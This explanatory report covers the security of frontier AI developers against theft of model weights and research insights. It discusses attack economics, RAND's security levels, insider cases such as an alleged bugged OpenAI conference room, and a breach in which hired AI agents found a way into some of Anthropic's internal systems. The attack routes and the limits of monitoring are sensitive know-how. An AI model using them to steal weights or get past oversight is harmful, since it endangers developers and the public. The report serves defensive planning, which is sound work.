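AI companies restrict access to their most capable hacking models, which raises the cost for attackers without approved access, though it is unclear by how much. ThreatDown, a security company, told the Journal that people can buy illicit access to accounts like Hacktron's for as little as $800. Attackers can also wait for comparable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider monitoring them. In *Breaking into PostHog*, Jaiswal, who led Hacktron's work on OpenAI, compared open-weight and restricted models on one difficult exploit. His rough guess was that the open-weight models were about four months behind,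 but none of the three finished the exploit.

### When an attack pays

A fall in cost matters most to a developer when an attack that was not worth attempting becomes worthwhile. Suppose an attacker has a chance *p* of succeeding and would gain a value *V*. The attempt costs *C*, and there is a chance *q* that the defenders catch the attacker, who then suffers a penalty *L*. On average, the attack pays when

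*pV* > *C* + *qL*

In an invented example, an outside attacker has a 5% chance of stealing something worth $2 million, so *pV* is $100,000. The chance of getting caught is 20% and the penalty is equivalent to losing $400,000, so *qL* is $80,000. Without AI, the job takes 60 days of specialist labour at $2,500 a day, so *C* is $150,000. Cost and risk come to $230,000, and the attacker expects to lose $130,000. With AI, the job takes six days of labour and $3,000 in tokens, so *C* falls to $18,000. Cost and risk then come to $98,000, and the attacker expects to gain $2,000.

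Hardly anyone would risk prison for $2,000, and catching slightly more attackers would wipe out the gain. But the lower cost lets attackers try more often. An attacker with $150,000 to spend can now afford eight attempts instead of one, each against a different developer. If the attempts are independent and each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 34%.

The change is also larger for attackers who don't fear punishment, for example because a government protects them. They can leave *qL* out of the sum. Without AI, high costs would deter such an attacker, who would lose $50,000 on average. With AI, the same attacker would gain $82,000 on average.

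### The recorder in the conference room

An insider may need to spend very little. US prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room where executives held leadership meetings and briefed government officials. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*, the device was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, a type sold on Amazon for $24.

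AI allegedly helped with both the device and the choice of room. Prosecutors say someone used a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife to ask about building a continuous audio recorder, making it start when people speak, adding Wi-Fi and encrypting the memory card. They also say Alfozan used an internal OpenAI tool to ask which rooms the company's leaders and outside partners met in. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, relaying a Fortune report, adds that he asked the tool about meetings with a Saudi ministry and with HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state AI company.

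If the allegations are true, the chatbot probably saved him little money. He studied computer science at MIT and had worked as an engineer for years, so he could probably have learned to program the board from ordinary guides. The chatbot may have saved him a few evenings of work and made the recorder more likely to work. The internal tool may have been more useful, because asking colleagues where the executives meet could have made them suspicious. But the chatbot and the tool both left records, and prosecutors now cite his questions as evidence of his intentions.

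OpenAI's security staff found the recorder on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Prosecutors think it had been there for about two days. OpenAI says it then used AI to work out who had planted it. Cameras elsewhere in the building had filmed Alfozan near the room, and in early October a new camera inside the room allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October.

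Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to a single charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). His lawyer, David Rizk, expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded.

The evidence presented since the arrest is mixed. In November, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A week later, they said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. According to the original complaint, OpenAI had recovered no files from the hidden recorder's memory card.

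On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. According to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*, he said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Alfozan must wear a GPS monitor and stay in the Northern District of California. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

### Why deterrence matters more for insiders

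AI can save an insider almost nothing on a $24 recorder. An insider benefits mainly if AI makes success more likely, for example by explaining unfamiliar code or helping a device work the first time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an employee could steal the same $2 million secret. The employee starts with a 20% chance of success, because they are already inside. They also have a 50% chance of getting caught, because the employer knows who has access, and they value the loss of their career and liberty at $1 million.

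| Insider's situation | Expected gain (*pV*) | Cost (*C*) | Expected penalty (*qL*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $400,000 | $5,000 | $500,000 | −$105,000 |
| AI lowers the cost only | $400,000 | $1,000 | $500,000 | −$101,000 |
| AI also raises the chance of success to 30% | $600,000 | $1,000 | $500,000 | +$99,000 |

The attack goes from a clear loss to a clear gain because its chance of success rises by ten percentage points. The $4,000 saving has almost no effect. To undo this change by making the attack more expensive, a developer would have to add $99,000 to the cost for someone who already has a desk and an account. Raising the chance of catching the employee from 50% to 60% would have the same effect. The developer can also limit what any one employee can reach, which lowers both *p* and *V*.

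Insiders at AI developers may also have better tools than the public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Some employees may also use versions without the usual safety filters. The paper recommends that companies tell regulators, in confidence, how much more their internal models could help a malicious insider than public models would. Few outsiders could make this comparison, which is directly relevant to *p*.

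Deterrence works only if the person deciding whether to attack would bear the loss. In October, the Saudi consulate offered to pay Alfozan's whole bond. Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* reports that Tse asked, "Is he risking anything?" and kept him in custody. The bond Tse accepted in November requires Alfozan to pay $500,000, with three old friends guaranteeing the rest. The consulate's offer is not evidence that anyone sponsored the alleged recording. But an employer has the same difficulty deterring a planted insider, whose backers may promise money, a new job or a safe place to live if the insider is caught.

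Some insiders don't weigh gains against penalties in this way. A coerced employee may fear the blackmailer more than the police, and someone with a grievance may accept a heavy personal loss. Insiders who do weigh them rely on their own estimate of the odds, so an employee who trusts a chatbot's advice too much may attempt an attack that is likely to fail. A failed attempt can still do harm.

### Defenders have the same tools

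AI can also help a developer's defenders, as OpenAI's tracing of the recorder shows. They can use it to lower *p* by fixing flaws before attackers find them, and to raise *q* by noticing more of what attackers do.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that AI already triages almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person sees them. He says OpenAI is increasingly connecting these alerts to limited automatic responses, but people still make the most consequential decisions. The company also uses its models to look continuously for paths an attacker could take, such as accounts with more access than they need. This is OpenAI's account of its own security, and Brockman gives no figures for missed attacks or false alarms.

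A developer has an advantage in finding flaws, because it can run a model over private code that outsiders have never seen. Repairing them depends much more on people. After the Hacktron and Hugging Face incidents, Brockman said that OpenAI had taken a quarter of its production engineers off their projects to work on defence, and that they had found and fixed several serious problems.

Some repairs are also outside the developer's control. TechRadar reports that programmers had corrected the flaw behind the forum break-in the year before, but had not labelled it a security risk, and the forum was still running the old version. Someone still had to recognise the correction's importance and install it. OpenAI quickly closed the hole on its own side, about 14 hours after Hacktron's first report, but it was responding to a friendly warning.

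Companies also don't all have access to the same models for defence. OpenAI offers its strongest security models through chosen partners, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. Jaiswal found the restrictions awkward even as a professional, and concluded that researchers like him can't rely on frontier models alone.

The invented outsider has a 5% chance of success. With AI, an outsider who fears arrest breaks even at 4.9%, so a slight improvement in defence would make the attack unprofitable. One who doesn't fear arrest breaks even at 0.9%, so defenders would have to cut the chance of success by more than four-fifths. AI scanning may achieve this for some kinds of flaw, but no published measurement shows that it has done so for a whole company.

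The reply is more convincing when the attacker is an insider, because an employer can watch its own systems closely and an employee can't easily avoid using them. Google's records contained Ding's uploads for more than a year before anyone looked. An AI system that read every such record, which would be too expensive to do with human analysts, might have flagged the uploads within days.

The recorder case is weaker evidence for AI monitoring than OpenAI implies. OpenAI has not explained what its AI system did, its staff had already found the device, and investigators also had camera footage. Hiding a microphone behind a television may create no computer record. AI monitoring can raise the chance of catching the person who hid it only if they leave traces elsewhere, as Alfozan allegedly did when he typed his questions into the company's tool.

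## Choosing a security level and checking that it is met

No developer can protect everything it owns against every attacker. Strong protection costs money and slows researchers down, so a developer has to decide which attackers it intends to stop and accept that stronger ones may succeed. The best-known scale for making that decision, from RAND's 2024 study on securing model weights, has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each of RAND's five classes of attacker.

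### How RAND built the scale

RAND listed 38 routes to a model's weights, drawing on published cases and interviews with 32 experts, including security staff from frontier companies and government specialists. Some routes are technical, such as exploiting a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. In others, attackers bribe an employee, get their own candidate hired or break into the building. Attackers have already used the great majority of these routes somewhere, and some need little money. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

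The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each route in a single operation against an average technology company. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance (RAND, 2024). Eight of the routes are realistic only for the two strongest classes, which consist mainly of state services.

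RAND used these estimates to assign protective measures to levels. A measure that blocks an attack route generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use that route. The researchers then adjusted the lists with the experts, because measures also need to back each other up. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that distinguish it |
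|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access records, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews, rewards for reporting flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by more than one person for sensitive actions, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
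| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The number of layers rises because a strong attacker may already know several flaws that nobody else has found, so the developer has to assume that some layers will fail.

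RAND also warns that extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker can try eleven independent routes. Ten have a 1% chance of success each, and the eleventh, a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, has a 30% chance. An attacker who tries all eleven succeeds about 37% of the time. Halving the chance of success on all ten well-defended routes lowers the total only to 33%, while halving it on the forgotten copy alone lowers the total to 23%. A developer that meets nearly all of SL3 may therefore be much less secure than that sounds.

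### Which insiders each level covers

SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels to cover insider threats. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2 but says they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company at SL2 may repel most outside hackers and still have little protection against an angry engineer.

Among insiders, RAND's SL3 covers only those with modest resources, such as disgruntled employees. Each class of attacker has all the abilities of the classes below it, so a planted, state-backed insider belongs at SL4 or SL5. At SL4, RAND adds measures that would seem strange in most companies, including occasional tests of employees' integrity and background checks on investors.

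### Separate levels for insights

In RAND's 2026 sequel on algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five separate levels, ISL1 to ISL5. These are based on the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights, but a developer can choose a different level for each. For example, they describe a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. The reverse makes less sense, because stolen weights can reveal some of the insights.

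The two lowest insight levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal rules for classifying information and a programme for detecting insiders, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a normal company could still manage it. Each level from ISL2 upwards also divides information more strictly, so fewer people know the whole of a technique. ISL4 and ISL5 would change daily life much more. Researchers might have to work in shielded rooms, undergo government-style vetting and accept limits on travel and communication.

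The experts rated many of the ways of getting insights from people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. So even a developer that expects only weak attackers has to think about what its staff say at conferences and parties.

### Making the choice

To choose a security level using these scales, a developer lists its assets, decides the strongest attacker worth resisting for each one, picks a level to match, and records what remains exposed. Deciding which attacker to resist needs the most judgement. A developer should plan for a foreign intelligence service only if the asset would interest the service and the loss would be serious enough to justify the cost of defence, even though almost anyone could in theory become a target.

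The table applies the procedure to two invented developers, a frontier company and a 40-person start-up that adapts a publicly available model to read medical scans.

| Developer and asset | Strongest attacker worth resisting | Level | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company: unreleased weights | Standard operation by a leading state service | SL4 | A state's top-priority operation |
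| Frontier company: training techniques | Criminal group, industrial spy or lone insider | ISL3 | State espionage, and what leavers remember |
| Frontier company: a discovery with military uses | Leading state service | ISL4, for a small team | Anything a team member chooses to reveal |
| Start-up: its adapted weights | Professional hacker, plus a departing employee | SL2, with a few SL3 measures | Organised spies and determined insiders |
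| Start-up: its methods | Professional hacker | ISL2 | Staff who join a rival |

The frontier company's third asset has a real counterpart. In December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened widely used encryption. According to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, a Chinese-language account of a Financial Times report, the agency said that a hostile state that stole the discoveries, or made them itself, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data. Limiting large data transfers would not protect a mathematical result, because it is compact, like other insights. The company can more realistically limit how many people know it.

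The start-up needs to protect only its own changes to the public model, and it can rent physical security from a cloud provider. SL2 would not cover threats from its employees, so the start-up adds a few measures from SL3, such as requiring a second person's approval before anyone exports the adapted weights. RAND generally recommends completing one level before spending on the next, but also says the levels should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. Adding a few SL3 measures seems sensible for a company that worries more about a departing engineer than a criminal syndicate.

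The scale covers only theft, so neither developer can use it to judge whether someone has tampered with its training data. Secure storage also doesn't prevent distillation. Each developer should record these gaps in the last column too, so that managers and customers don't assume a security level covers every threat.

### Why the higher levels take years

In a 2024 announcement, RAND listed several measures that companies could adopt within a year, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. None was widespread at the time. The higher security levels take longer to reach because they require changes to buildings, hardware and hiring.

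At SL4, a developer no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so it has to build the limits into specialised equipment. This may change how it sets up a data centre. At SL5, it keeps all weights that aren't in production use on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND thought this level impossible to reach in 2024 and expected that companies would need help from the national security community. Arnold (2025) points out in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months.

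Thiergart (2025) co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of around 40 people from across the industry that wants to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years. In her conference talk *Security*, she argues that government methods won't transfer directly, because security clearances take too long for AI companies, many of their key technical staff are not US citizens, few frontier engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert, and strict compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much. She therefore wants new forms of vetting and other substitutes for the usual government rules. Nobody yet knows, she says, whether a company could keep answering customers' questions from a system at SL5.

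A data centre that opens in three years will hold the models of that time, so a developer has to choose its security level for those models rather than today's. For this reason, RAND makes an exception to its advice to complete one level at a time, and says that a developer that may need to climb several levels quickly should start the slowest measures early. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend an early start on the facilities, staff vetting and supply-chain checks for protecting insights.

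A developer can prepare early without committing to work under the strictest rules. It can leave space for isolated rooms and order suitable hardware now, then decide later whether to restrict its researchers. This wastes some money if the developer turns out not to need SL4, but a developer that needs SL4 and has prepared nothing may have to choose between delaying a model and keeping it in a building that can't protect it.

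### What companies have promised

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, lists the attackers the company does not expect to stop. Anthropic protects its most capable models under a standard called ASL-3, which differs from RAND's similarly named SL3, especially in how it treats insiders. Under ASL-3, the company aims to protect weights from most non-state attackers, including criminals and corporate spies. It excludes state programmes that specifically target it, about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, and "sophisticated insiders".

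Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as those who have continuous access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on permissions, not skill, so an ordinary engineer whose job involves these systems could count as sophisticated. Such engineers are the employees best placed to steal the weights, yet Anthropic's standard excludes them, while RAND's SL3 does not. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights, which gives some protection against these insiders, but it doesn't claim that this is enough.

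The company's next report, in August, kept sophisticated insiders and the strongest state attackers out of scope, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet stop them. It said the task is getting harder because developers are renting computers from more providers, some less secure than others, and because attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. It added that stealing the weights becomes more attractive as developers block distillation and check their customers more carefully.

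Anthropic has also changed what it promises to do alone. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For models that could automate AI research, it also recommends controls on malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive. In its own, more modest plan, Anthropic promises ambitious security research and complete records of critical development work, which AI would search for signs of theft or misconduct.

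Anthropic justifies this change by arguing that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. This argument applies less well to theft than to decisions about releasing a model, because better security protects a company's own weights even if its rivals do nothing. But if a rival has a similar model and weaker security, a thief can steal that one instead, and the public is no safer. Anthropic partly allows for this difference. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Its weights would then also be the ones most worth stealing.

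Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's scale directly. It recommended security at around SL2 for models that could significantly help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons of mass destruction, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Since RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, the SL2 recommendation does not by itself require protection against them. OpenAI's 2025 framework tied security to its own grades of model capability, "High" and "Critical", instead of RAND's levels, which makes it harder to compare with the other two.

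Governments have mostly asked developers to choose and publish their own security goals. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, for models that pose systemic risks. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework based mainly on the code. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. New York has amended its RAISE Act to follow a similar approach. A developer can comply with rules like these by setting a fairly modest goal, so outsiders still need to ask whether the goal is high enough and whether the developer has met it.

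### Testing a claimed level

Outside testers, known as red teams, can try to break in. RAND includes outside reviews from SL2 upwards. At SL3, it asks for an elite, well-funded team that can see the system's design and code, and that also tests what an insider could do. At SL4, it says developers should regularly try to steal their own weights.

A successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the system is secure. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. A developer would need 59 failures in a row to show that the chance is below 5%. In practice, attempts aren't independent, because the same team tends to miss the same things. Testers also work under rules that real attackers ignore, so they can't blackmail an employee's family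 or spend two years getting someone hired.

Auditors check whether a developer has the measures it claims. They can examine records, interview staff and look at settings that an outside attacker would never see. But a company can have every measure on the list and still have set one up badly. The scope of an audit may also be narrow. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, and it states that this review doesn't assess results. A separate outside review of its risk reports would examine the reasoning and the redactions, but Anthropic requires it only in certain cases, such as when a heavily redacted report covers models that can automate AI research. The public can check less. According to ai.rud.is, the August report lists ten measures for protecting weights, but Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without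 identifying which six.

Incident reports describe real failures, including some involving insiders. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an access key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights, but the contractors had already been misusing the models for about two weeks.

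A company can report only the failures it notices, and some failures also disable the records that would reveal them. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking filters for biological risks were off on the systems that outside workers used to rate its models' answers. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught. Around 50,000 people had access to those systems. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. This failure exposed models to misuse rather than theft, but a broken alarm on a server holding model weights could go unnoticed in the same way.

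### The Cathedral breach

In October 2026, Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, reported that it had broken into some of Anthropic's internal systems. It was taking part in a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Its researchers had tried for several days to break in directly and failed. They then sent AI agents to look for another way in, and the agents found one in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

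The agents used flaws in business software made by other companies to reach meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages. UA.News' *Cathedral accessed Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports that some of those messages discussed advanced AI models. Anthropic says that Cathedral entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems and didn't reach source code or weights. It also says that its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

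The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, which summarises the Washington Post's reporting. Cathedral says it minimised its access to data. It sells cybersecurity services to the government, so it benefits if officials are alarmed. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

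Nobody reached Anthropic's weights in the breach, so it doesn't disprove the company's claims about them. The breach is more relevant to the security of insights, which an attacker may find in Slack messages and meeting transcripts. It also exposed a gap that SL3 should close, since RAND expects suppliers at that level to be about as secure as the developer itself.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

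On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. Reuters could not confirm the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

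Neither company disputes the rating in the responses summarised by Protothema, a Greek news site. Anthropic said that stopping advanced state attackers would take more investment and cooperation with the government. OpenAI said that protecting its models was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of defence, including AI tools. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) adds that Anthropic said it had already spent significant sums on securing its weights.

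The rating is hard to check because the published accounts omit who carried out the assessments and which measures were missing, but it fits the other evidence. Anthropic doesn't claim to stop the insiders with the most access, so it can hardly claim to meet all of SL3. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Both the rating and her estimate are informal, but together they suggest that the leading companies have made little progress in 18 months.

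They may have improved their defences considerably in that time and still moved up the scale only a little. RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop, and AI has since made those attackers more capable. A company that completed RAND's 2024 list for SL3 might no longer stop a criminal syndicate in 2026. Someone who claims a level should therefore say when they assessed it and what tools they assumed the attacker had.

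Rosen told the Financial Times that reaching a higher level would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which would slow the improvement of models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Her call for a requirement is persuasive, because a company that slows down alone risks losing customers to its competitors.

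### Whether any level can stop a state

RAND's experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about individual measures. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, but others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

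Experiments can't easily settle these disagreements. No red team can reproduce an operation of that size, and the record of past attacks is incomplete because, according to national security experts RAND spoke to, the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer that has seen no sign of a state attack can't conclude that its defences worked. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed judgements about what ought to be enough. RAND claims only that someone could "plausibly" say an SL5 system would stop most of the attackers it faces.

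Several US intelligence agencies have lost closely guarded secrets, which supports the pessimists. But a state can't treat every target as its top priority. RAND estimates that the leading services can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of the most intensive kind. To steal from a developer that has reached SL4, a state would have to use one of that handful, along with rare tools that it could lose if they were detected. SL4 would therefore probably be enough for most developers, but it may not be for the company with the world's most capable model, because its weights could well be among the few targets that justify such an operation.

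Even that company gains something by delaying the theft. If it releases a better model every six months, a thief who takes an extra year to succeed gets a model two generations old. Delay helps much less when the danger comes from what the stolen model can do, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous after its developer releases a better one.

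## Hiring, vetting and monitoring staff

RAND's SL3 requires a programme against insider threats, and much of that work falls to recruiters and managers rather than engineers. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, divide the work into measures an employer takes before and after trusting someone, with leadership and culture supporting both. Paul Martin used to run the British body that advises on personnel security, now called the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA).

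According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders began to do harm only after joining, rather than arriving with hostile intentions. Planted insiders may be better at staying hidden, so the known cases probably understate their share. Even so, a developer that relied on screening applicants would miss most insiders of the kinds that employers have caught. Martin and Mercer also call the evidence on insider risk flimsy. Much of the advice to employers rests on practitioners' experience and a few well-studied failures.

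### Checking who the applicant is

Employers first have to verify that applicants are who they claim to be. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites North Korean operatives who got IT jobs at American companies using stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some used "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps company laptops running so that people abroad can log in through them. Anthropic has also reported false applicants.

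Comparing documents with official records exposes an invented person but may miss a stolen identity, because the records belong to someone real. The employer also has to match the documents to the new hire's face, ideally in person on the first day, when it can hand over the laptop instead of posting it. Remote work makes this harder. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, CISA's revised Insider Threat Mitigation Guide covers how remote work affects an employer's control over access and the use of AI to deceive.

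Identity checks do not stop insiders who applied under their real names. Linwei Ding, who stole Google's files, was an engineer with a genuine job history, and a planted insider may have one too.

### What a background check can find

Most technology companies buy commercial background checks, which typically cover only criminal records and past employment. Gekker and colleagues consider these checks insufficient because they can't reveal whether someone has money troubles that a blackmailer could exploit or is in contact with a foreign intelligence service.

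Government investigators look at an applicant's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. They may also use a polygraph, and an applicant who lies to them can face legal penalties as well as lose the job. Gekker and colleagues describe two ways of extending this vetting to AI developers. The government could give full security clearances to researchers in sensitive roles, which would also let companies see classified intelligence about who is targeting them. Or it could run selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a clearance.

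Selected government checks look more practical than security clearances. Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force has pointed out that clearances are slow and that many key researchers are not US citizens, but neither problem necessarily rules out a narrower search. The search would also give developers information they can't buy about a candidate's contacts, because it would draw on what the government already knows. Gekker and colleagues themselves warn that overly strict vetting can slow research and put off talented applicants.

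Even the most thorough vetting sometimes fails. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects failures from nuclear sites, intelligence agencies, armies and banks. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Leonid Smirnov had been a trusted employee of a Russian nuclear facility for many years when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992.

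Other insiders have nothing in their past for vetting to find. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Opening the vault required two managers, so the thieves held both managers' families hostage. Prosecutors later accused one manager of being a willing participant, but a court acquitted him.

The Ding case, which Gekker and colleagues cite in support of deeper vetting, is better evidence for repeating checks than for making the initial ones stricter, because the Chinese start-up offered him a job three years after Google hired him. They also recommend repeating checks periodically and whenever someone's access changes significantly. A repeat check can find new debts or foreign contacts, but only if they leave a record and someone asks at the right time.

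### Who does this work at AI companies

In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its staff. Anthropic has also set up a national security advisory council, whose members include a former deputy director of the CIA. Anthropic says it vets staff strictly and monitors for insider risk.

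Unlike most technology managers, these recruits know how intelligence services approach people. But agencies like the ones they came from have also had serious insider cases. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. He also avoided posts that would have required a polygraph. Bunn and Sagan conclude that the people who know most about an organisation's defences need especially close oversight. At an AI developer, those people include the internal-risk team.

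### Training staff to recognise an approach

OpenAI warns its staff that outsiders may offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them. It tells them not to wear its logo outside the office, to use laptop privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case an outsider has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings, according to Mint.

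Training works best against outsiders who try to recruit an employee gradually. An employee who recognises the first odd request can report it before doing anything that a blackmailer could use. Training does nothing to stop someone who wants to sell secrets, and may even teach them what to avoid. It can also fail with an employee who has already made a mistake and expects to lose their job for admitting it. A developer should therefore promise that staff who report an approach promptly won't suffer for it, even if they have already said too much.

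### Warnings that nobody passes on

Colleagues often notice a problem before any system detects it. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. In 97% of cases, the insider's behaviour had already worried supervisors or coworkers, but the organisation had ignored it.

In 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors for years, yet every formal evaluation he received was positive. Removing an officer took a lot of work, and Hasan was about to transfer to another base anyway. Some officers also feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look like discrimination. Detailed notes on his conduct stayed local, so the investigators who later reviewed his file saw only the favourable reports. Two counterterrorism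 offices each believed the other was watching his emails.

A manager at an AI developer makes the same mistake on a smaller scale by giving a troubling engineer a good review and passing them to another team. One remedy is a single team that receives reports from managers, personnel staff and security. CISA published advice on forming such teams in January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*.

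Worrying behaviour can be an unreliable sign of sabotage despite the 97% figure. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of whom are malicious, and all five worry their colleagues. If 5% of the honest staff also worry their colleagues, because they are going through a divorce or have a short temper, the company receives reports on about 255 people, of whom only 2% are malicious. Martin and Mercer report that practitioners are still struggling to find reliable early signs of an insider, and that traits such as narcissism are linked to only a slightly higher risk.

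### Why most alarms are false

Automated monitoring has the same difficulty. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT team, which studies insider cases, advises employers in its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* to establish a baseline of normal behaviour for networks and staff. Software can then flag anyone who departs from it, such as an engineer who suddenly copies thousands of files at night.

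Suppose the same company installs a monitor that catches 80% of malicious insiders and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else.

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | about 50 | about 54 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 4,945 | about 4,946 |
| Total | 5 | 4,995 | 5,000 |

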